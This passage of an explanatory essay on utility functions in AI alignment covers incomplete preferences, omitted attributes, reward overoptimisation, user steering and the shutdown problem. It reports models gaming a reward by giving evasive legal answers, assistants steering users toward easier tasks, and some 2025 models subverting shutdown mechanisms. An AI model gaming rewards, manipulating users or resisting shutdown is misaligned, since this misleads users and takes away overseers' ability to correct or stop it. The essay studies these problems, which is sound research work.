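If the designer instead records a tie, the system will recommend moving as soon as the salary rises by 500 dollars. It will give that advice to everyone like Ines, even though none of them has decided that the move is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that AI systems could steer people in this way towards particular careers or forms of society.

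Some economists model choices and tastes separately. In their models, a person's tastes may have gaps, meaning pairs of options she can't rank, but are never circular. Her choices may be circular because she has to pick an option even where her tastes have a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti's results partly fit this. Forced choices violated transitivity far more often than answers in which people could report a gap or a tie, and the gaps and ties people had reported explained about a third of those violations.

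A second defence is that a person with gaps can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose Ines has signed a contract in the rich country that includes the raise:

1. She holds R+. A relocation agent offers her a place in the democracy, D, in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. The agent then offers her R, the same contract without the raise. She has no preference between D and R either, so she may accept again.

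She now holds R, having given up R+, which she prefers. The agent can repeat the two trades, cutting her salary by 500 dollars each time, until she clearly prefers the democracy to the rich country. Someone with circular preferences is glad to make every trade in a money pump, whereas Ines has no objection to these trades but could also refuse them. If she decided each one by a coin flip, she would make both trades in a round only a quarter of the time. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson developed the most extensive argument of this kind. He used it to defend completeness, then used completeness to defend the other axioms.

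The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that Ines can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she turned down earlier. She can still trade R+ for D, but she must then refuse R, which is worse than R+. She can accept a new offer in the rich country if it pays at least as much as R+. Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule and proved that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it can't be exploited in this way.

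The rule works because Ines never ends up with something worse than an option she could have kept. If she has no preference between a new offer and what she holds, she checks the offer against everything she has given up. If the new offer is better than what she holds, she doesn't need to check, because any past option better than the offer would, by transitivity, also be better than what she holds, and the rule has already prevented that.

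Gustafsson can object by appealing to his principle that a choice should depend only on what a person can still get. Someone who was offered D and R without ever having had R+ may choose either, and it seems odd that Ines may not. She also comes to behave like someone with complete preferences, because each option she gives up rules out more offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's and Petersen's replies count against the principle. They also report that many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms. Ines meets this requirement, since she could settle on a weight of 0.5.

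Exploitation is a weak reason to require complete preferences in kidney allocation, because nobody trades with the allocation software. But a committee could still end up with a worse policy by replacing its transplant policy with a very different one that it can't rank against the first, then replacing that with a slightly worse version of the first. The committee can avoid this by keeping a record of rejected policies and checking each new proposal against it.

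### Reasons behind a preference

Even a preference with no gaps may describe someone's values poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a system can't learn from a list of preferences alone how to extend them to new cases. For example, two people who favour the same patient for different reasons may disagree about the next one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it expresses only that one thing is better than another. Thick concepts, such as health, beauty and honesty, both describe and evaluate. Calling a doctor's reply dishonest describes how it relates to the truth and also criticises it.

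A designer can respond by making honesty an attribute with its own score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but doubt that it is enough, partly because the scores themselves take reasoning to work out. To score helpfulness, an assistant must work out what the person is trying to do and whether the reply helped. To judge whether an action is universalisable, it must imagine what would happen if everyone acted that way. They also object that the utility function still assumes an exchange rate between honesty and kindness without including the reasons for it.

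The objection about complex concepts applies more to crude scoring than to utility functions, because multi-attribute theory doesn't limit how a designer calculates a score. Language models already judge fairly complex criteria when they check rubrics, though they make many errors. The objection about exchange rates is harder to answer, because every weighted sum sets exchange rates between the values it adds.

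In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI researchers examine these assumptions. Starting from four influential papers on learning from human feedback, they collected papers that cite them and read 94 closely. Of these, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't say whose values the AI should follow.

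Some of these figures are unsurprising because Smart and colleagues started with papers on training AI from human preferences, and most papers that cite those papers will use preferences too. They acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into this kind of training. Their annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick, so the figure of 66% for thin accounts is unreliable. The survey shows that many researchers don't explain why preferences should represent values, but it doesn't test whether preferences represent them badly.

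Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on anthropology, which studies values as people practise them in particular communities. On this view, "dignity" may mean one thing in a hospice and another in a prison, so researchers should ask the people there what it means to them before scoring it. This supports modelling values in bounded domains, but it is also a reason not to reuse a weight from one domain in another.

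### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human choice in three stages. Ines would go through them as follows:

1. Evaluate: she judges the options separately by each value. The democracy is better for freedom and the rich country is better for security.
2. Commensurate: where she can, she combines these judgements into one ranking that suits the context, perhaps with reasons for the trade-offs. She ranks R+ above R but leaves D unranked against both.
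3. Decide: she acts on this partial ranking. She never picks R when R+ is available, but the ranking allows either R+ or D.

The second stage can produce different rankings in different settings, which would explain why people in a particular role accept trade-offs that they would refuse in general.

The model describes people and is not a design for AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people often act from habit instead of going through all three stages. A program could learn someone's values by inferring the judgements behind her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone may not provide enough information, and suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of concepts such as honesty.

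Telling goals from mistakes then becomes harder, because Ines may also have picked at random from two unranked options. Asking for her reasons would help, although some people in the kidney interviews changed their minds as they talked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the model but don't test whether it predicts choices better than a utility function.

### What the alternatives cost

A designer who doesn't want a single scale still needs a compact way to represent preferences, because a list of comparisons would be enormous and give no guidance about new options. The table applies four such representations to Ines's three options, along with an ordinary utility function for comparison.

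| Representation | R+ or R? | D or R? | D or R+? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function (weight 0.5 on freedom) | R+ | D | D | Hides gaps |
| Vector-valued reward | R+ | Unranked | Unranked | Ranks few pairs when there are many attributes |
| Conditional preference network | R+ | Unranked | Unranked | Can't weigh one attribute against another |
| Interval utility | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Can miss clear improvements |
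| Fixed priorities (freedom first) | R+ | D | D | Tiny gains on the first value outweigh everything else |

A vector-valued reward keeps a separate score for each value. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This matches Ines's preferences exactly, but it ranks fewer pairs of options as attributes are added. If scores were random and independent, one option would beat the other in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in only 1 in 32 pairs with the six attributes of the heart transplant study. A designer can rank more pairs by adding a range of acceptable weights, like Ines's 0.4 to 0.6, but then has to justify the ends of the range.

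A conditional preference network stores preferences about one attribute at a time, other things being equal. A film viewer might say that she prefers comedies to documentaries at ten in the evening, the reverse at six, and short films to long ones at any time. Such statements are easy to give and need no numbers, but a program can't work out from them whether she would rather see a long documentary or a short comedy at six, since each is better in one respect. It also can't use them to rank lotteries, which requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. The method therefore suits recommending films better than choosing between risky treatments.

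Interval utilities give each option a range instead of a number. From Ines's weights, R gets 0.42 to 0.58 and R+ gets 0.44 to 0.61. If an option wins only when its whole range lies above the other's, the program can't rank R+ above R, even though R+ is better. A looser rule, under which an option wins when both ends of its range are higher, ranks R+ above R. But it also ranks D, with a range of 0.48 to 0.62, above both, although Ines has no such preference. Separate ranges don't record that the same weight applies to all three options.

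Fixed priorities compare options on the most important value first and consider the next one only if they tie. They can represent an absolute rule, such as never operating without consent. They rank every pair of options, so they don't represent Ines's uncertainty. If freedom came first, they would keep her in the democracy however poor she became, as long as it was even slightly freer. Designers can soften the priorities by ignoring small differences, but that can produce circular choices like those among Lee, Maya and Nils. They can also set a minimum level for the first value and maximise the second above it, but two almost identical options are then treated very differently if only one meets the minimum.

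Real preferences may not fit any of these alternatives. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which failures of completeness and transitivity appear together. Most models that drop one of these conditions keep the other. Theorists have shown that a model without either is coherent, but nobody has developed one in the standard framework for risk or tested it on data. Petersen's rule depends on transitivity, so it would not protect someone whose preferences were both incomplete and intransitive.

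Any system that allows gaps in its ranking also needs a way to handle them. Allocation software could list the patients it can't rank and let a committee decide, or hold a lottery among them. It should not learn from the outcomes as if they revealed a preference. There is no time to consult anyone when a self-driving car is about to hit something, so its designers have to settle the trade-off in advance, even if the people they consulted could not settle it.

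## What happens when a system optimises the function hard or leaves its domain?

The studies so far mostly tested utility functions on choices similar to those people had already answered questions about. A system that searches hard for high scores may find options that nobody thought to ask about. A general assistant may also have to combine functions from several domains, and may be able to influence which domain it works in next. Each of these cases can go wrong even if every function predicts people's answers well within its own domain.

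### An attribute missing from the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a designer lists only some of the attributes people care about. In its main example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the scores on these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise the sum of revenue and engagement.

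Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no score can fall below 0. The table shows what happens as the system works:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total the system maximises | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

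Raising revenue and engagement from 1 to 3 lowers the other two scores by only 0.6, but raising them from 6 to 7 lowers the others by 2.7. True utility peaks when all four scores are 5, but the system keeps raising revenue and engagement past that point because the total it maximises is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If some well-being were left, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and score higher, so it would not have settled. This happens even if the system has no goal that opposes well-being, because well-being uses up resources.

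People may still be better off overall in that final state. A second theorem says when they will not be, and it needs four conditions:

- People always want more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of the shared resources.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.
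- The system keeps going until the total it maximises is as high as it can get.

For any level of utility, however low, people end up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer listed and whatever method the system uses.

The second condition typically holds when extra units of an attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. It fails if every unit of every attribute is worth 1 and uses one unit of attention, because revenue could then replace well-being forever without loss, though few people think it could. The last two conditions are more doubtful in practice, because many systems stop well short of the maximum and in some domains an omitted attribute can't fall very far.

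*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small real case in which researchers trained models to answer legal questions. The reward depended on surface features of the answer and did not penalise non-committal answers. The models became non-committal, and on 84 held-out examples their reward rose but their accuracy did not. The effect appeared in every task, though it was weaker in one about consumer contracts. An audit like the one for driving rewards could have caught this, but only if the auditor had thought to compare a committed answer with an evasive one.

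### When more optimisation starts to hurt

A function can also list the right attributes and include something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

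The reward ranks the two common replies correctly, but 40% of it comes from a spurious feature that gives the highest reward to reply 3, which is rare and the worst. Suppose the system writes several replies and sends the one with the highest reward. With one reply, the average quality is 0.74. With four it is 0.84, because the best reply is usually sent. With ten it falls to 0.81, and with a hundred to 0.47, because reply 3 is then among them 87% of the time.

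*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise or fall throughout, rise to a peak and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Some reward errors are harmless, and some even help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks them correctly, so the error does no harm when a system chooses the best of many replies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that giving a mediocre reply less reward than it deserves can make a model learn the best reply much faster. The dangerous errors are those that favour bad options the system can find.

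How much would a designer have to tell a very capable system to rule out such errors? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit. They study a system that maximises a fixed function of outcomes and knows its environment well. The function must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × [V·log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

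V is the lowest average value that counts as safe. ε is roughly the value people would get if the system pursued an arbitrary goal, which is close to 0. p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, so the designer must describe roughly 1/p safe outcomes in case the others turn out to be unattainable.

If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the limit is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure, because they think that describing a single outcome might take terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. So the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

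The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. But someone who dislikes a blackout in one town will dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that clusters don't help much, because a cluster is about as hard to attain as any outcome in it. But some safe fallbacks, such as leaving a power grid to its staff, are nearly always attainable. This fits badly with the theorem's further assumption that what people value is independent of what the system can attain.

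### Adding functions from different domains

Suppose an assistant has learned one function for Ana's health and another for her entertainment, and has to plan her Saturday. Plan A includes a physiotherapy session and a mediocre film. Plan B skips the session to make time for her favourite film.

| Plan | Health | Film | Sum | Sum with health × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 80.3 |
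| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 50.7 |

Multiplying the health function by 100 reverses the choice of plan but changes none of the choices the function implies about health, so no question about health alone could show which version is right.

Running both scales from 0 to 1 treats the step from the worst film to the best as equal to the step from the worst state of health to the best, so it doesn't solve the problem. If 0 on the health scale means death, skipping one session might lower the health score by 0.001, and the system will always choose the film, but if 0 means a stiff shoulder, it will usually choose the session.

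Functions learned with the noisy choice formula have the same problem, because their scale reflects how consistently people chose. If people pick a correctly spelled reply over a misspelled one 98% of the time, and a more honest reply over a less honest one 73% of the time, adding the two rewards makes spelling count nearly four times as much as honesty.

Someone has to compare outcomes across domains to put them on a common scale. The assistant could ask Ana what improvement in her health would make up for her film score falling from 0.7 to 0.3. If she says a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, one point of health is worth four points of film, and plan A scores higher, 3.5 to 2.7. If the domains are additively independent, each further domain needs one more such comparison.

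Ana may not be able to give an exact rate, just as Ines couldn't rank the democracy against the rich country, but a rough one is sometimes enough. Plan A is better whenever a point of health is worth more than 1.33 points of film, so the assistant can choose it if Ana is sure the rate is at least two. If the range of rates she finds reasonable includes 1.33, the assistant should show her both plans. When the functions come from different groups, such as a health function from patients and a cost function from managers, somebody also has to decide whose comparison to use.

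### Steering the user towards easier requests

An assistant could use only the function for its current task and avoid cross-domain comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write such a function as R(s, c), the reward for state s in context c, where the context might be the user's latest instruction. But if the system maximises its total reward over a long period, it adds up the functions anyway:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

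Suppose a user wants ten turns of help with her tax return. Tax is difficult for the assistant, so it scores an average of 0.5 per turn, for a total of 5. It averages 0.9 per turn on quizzes. If it spends one turn suggesting a quiz, scoring 0.2, and she agrees, its total is 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3. The suggestion raises the expected total even if there is only a one in ten chance that she agrees, although she wanted help with her taxes.

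The designer could remove the incentive by subtracting 0.4 from every quiz score, without changing how the assistant behaves during a quiz. But the right correction depends on how well the assistant does at each task. If its tax score rises to 0.7 per turn, it will gain by steering quiz players towards their tax returns.

A system has an incentive to change its users' tastes only if its training or planning counts rewards from later contexts. A model that learns only from scores for single replies has no such incentive, but a feed trained to maximise engagement over months does, because changing users' tastes can raise its later scores.

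Shutdown is an extreme change of context because no reward arrives afterwards. An assistant that averages 0.5 reward per turn would lose reward by being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause the button to be pressed.

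### Leaving different sequences of contexts unranked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems whose preferences are complete only locally, an idea they adapt from Thornley's work on shutdown. Such a system ranks all possible conversations that have the same contexts, changing at the same times, so it still prefers a correct tax answer to a wrong one. But it does not rank ten turns of tax against one turn of tax and nine of quiz, whatever the scores in each, so it has no reason to steer the user from one to the other.

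They admit that it is "unclear how to perform such engineering at scale". Thornley and colleagues developed a method for training agents to be indifferent to how long they run, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it may not work when the context changes.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) have since developed that line of work in gridworlds, which are simple games on a board of squares. Their agents collect coins and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The training rewards agents for doing well given the game's length, and for being equally likely to choose each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

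*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this indifference greatly reduces how much an agent collects. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and a hundred in a long one. An ordinary agent makes the game longer and gets a hundred, while an indifferent agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent collects.

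Indifference to context would cause a similar problem. If a user mentions chest pain while asking about a recipe, a good assistant should change the subject, but an assistant that doesn't rank sequences of contexts has no reason to. It also has no reason not to suggest a quiz at random. The proposal therefore needs a rule for who may change the context, such as leaving it to the user except in emergencies, but whoever writes the rule still has to rank some contexts.

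### Keeping the system uncertain

A system that doesn't know exactly what people want may have a reason to let them decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. In it, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action to a person, who can approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always knows which case holds, asking is worth 6, because she approves the action only when it is good. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so asking is better than acting when e is below 0.4. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, any chance that she decides wrongly makes asking worse than acting.

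*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of this result for systems that learn from people's preferences. The system always stays under a person's supervision if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it does so only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility function. A reward model that gives each reply a single number doesn't track this uncertainty.

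Forcing people to choose between options they don't rank weakens the safeguard, because the system mistakes their arbitrary choices for errors. If Ines's choices lead the robot to estimate e at 0.45, asking her is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so the robot stops asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system has to allow for incomplete preferences.

The person also needs the system's information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can affect a system's incentive to avoid shutdown. If the system has read a report that the person hasn't seen, it may expect her to block a good action, which raises e.

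*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues more optimistically that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad, which gives a system that cares what people want a reason to comply. This works only if the system treats the request as informative.

Uncertainty about weights doesn't help when an attribute is missing. If none of the functions the system considers possible includes well-being, the system can become confident about the weights on revenue and engagement and stop asking people what they prefer.

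### Hard limits

A designer can instead forbid certain actions whatever the score. Benavoli and colleagues explain why an additive utility function cannot express even a simple rule such as shutting down when asked and otherwise continuing. Suppose a task is worth 10 and shutting down has a fixed value, whatever the person says. If that value is 20, the system shuts down even when nobody has asked it to, and if it is 5, the system continues even when somebody has asked it to stop. The value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction, so the function needs an interaction between the two.

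An interaction with a finite penalty is not a hard limit. If ignoring an instruction to stop carries a penalty of 100, a task worth 150 outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction strict priority over every task, which breaks the continuity axiom. They say that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data. A large enough finite penalty would fit any finite set of comparisons, so no such set could establish the priority.

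Giving a model a written priority also doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that the system would shut down when they started the next one. Some leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

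A hard limit works best when it is easy to tell whether an action breaks it, as with "stop when told to".

Limits can also protect omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in the total it maximises is a real gain. In the feed example, this would leave the system nothing to do, because all the attention is already in use. If diversity and well-being had started at 5, the system could have reached the best possible feed by raising revenue and engagement to 5 as well. But the designer has to make the system protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

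### Small tasks and repeated questions

A bounded task limits how much damage a wrong utility function can do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system whose utility function covers only a fixed period has no reason to keep running afterwards. A program that allocates hearts can, at worst, choose badly among compatible patients. But something other than the utility function has to enforce the boundary, for example by withholding access to email or money. If the task is open-ended, such as driving on public roads or working in a company's software, the boundary rules out fewer actions.

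Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises by stopping training early or keeping the model close to an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a designer can give, some function optimised to some limited degree will usually do better than a system that knows nothing. The proof doesn't establish how much optimisation is best. In the example with three replies, the best number of attempts was four, and finding that number requires a measure of quality that doesn't rely on the flawed reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support.

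Periodic re-elicitation means asking people again as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. In the starting feed, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to list the first two. At 5 each, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system because any list of two would now make things worse. If they check only when revenue and engagement have reached 7, they will have lost everything they gained.

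The guarantee of improvement therefore holds only if people check the system often relative to how fast it changes things, and if the system does not waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

Repeated questions and limits on side effects work better together. Each time, the designers could list the most and the least sensitive attribute and hold the others fixed. In the feed, the system would first balance revenue against diversity, then engagement against well-being, and reach 5 on all four. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to the best state in their model, but it requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

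People also have to notice the missing attribute, and the system must not have shaped their answers. The user whom the assistant steered into a quiz may honestly say, when it asks, that she would like another one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that optimises for people's current preferences may shift those preferences in undesirable ways, and that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Designers can at least compare users' answers with those of people who haven't used the system, or with the answers users gave before they started.
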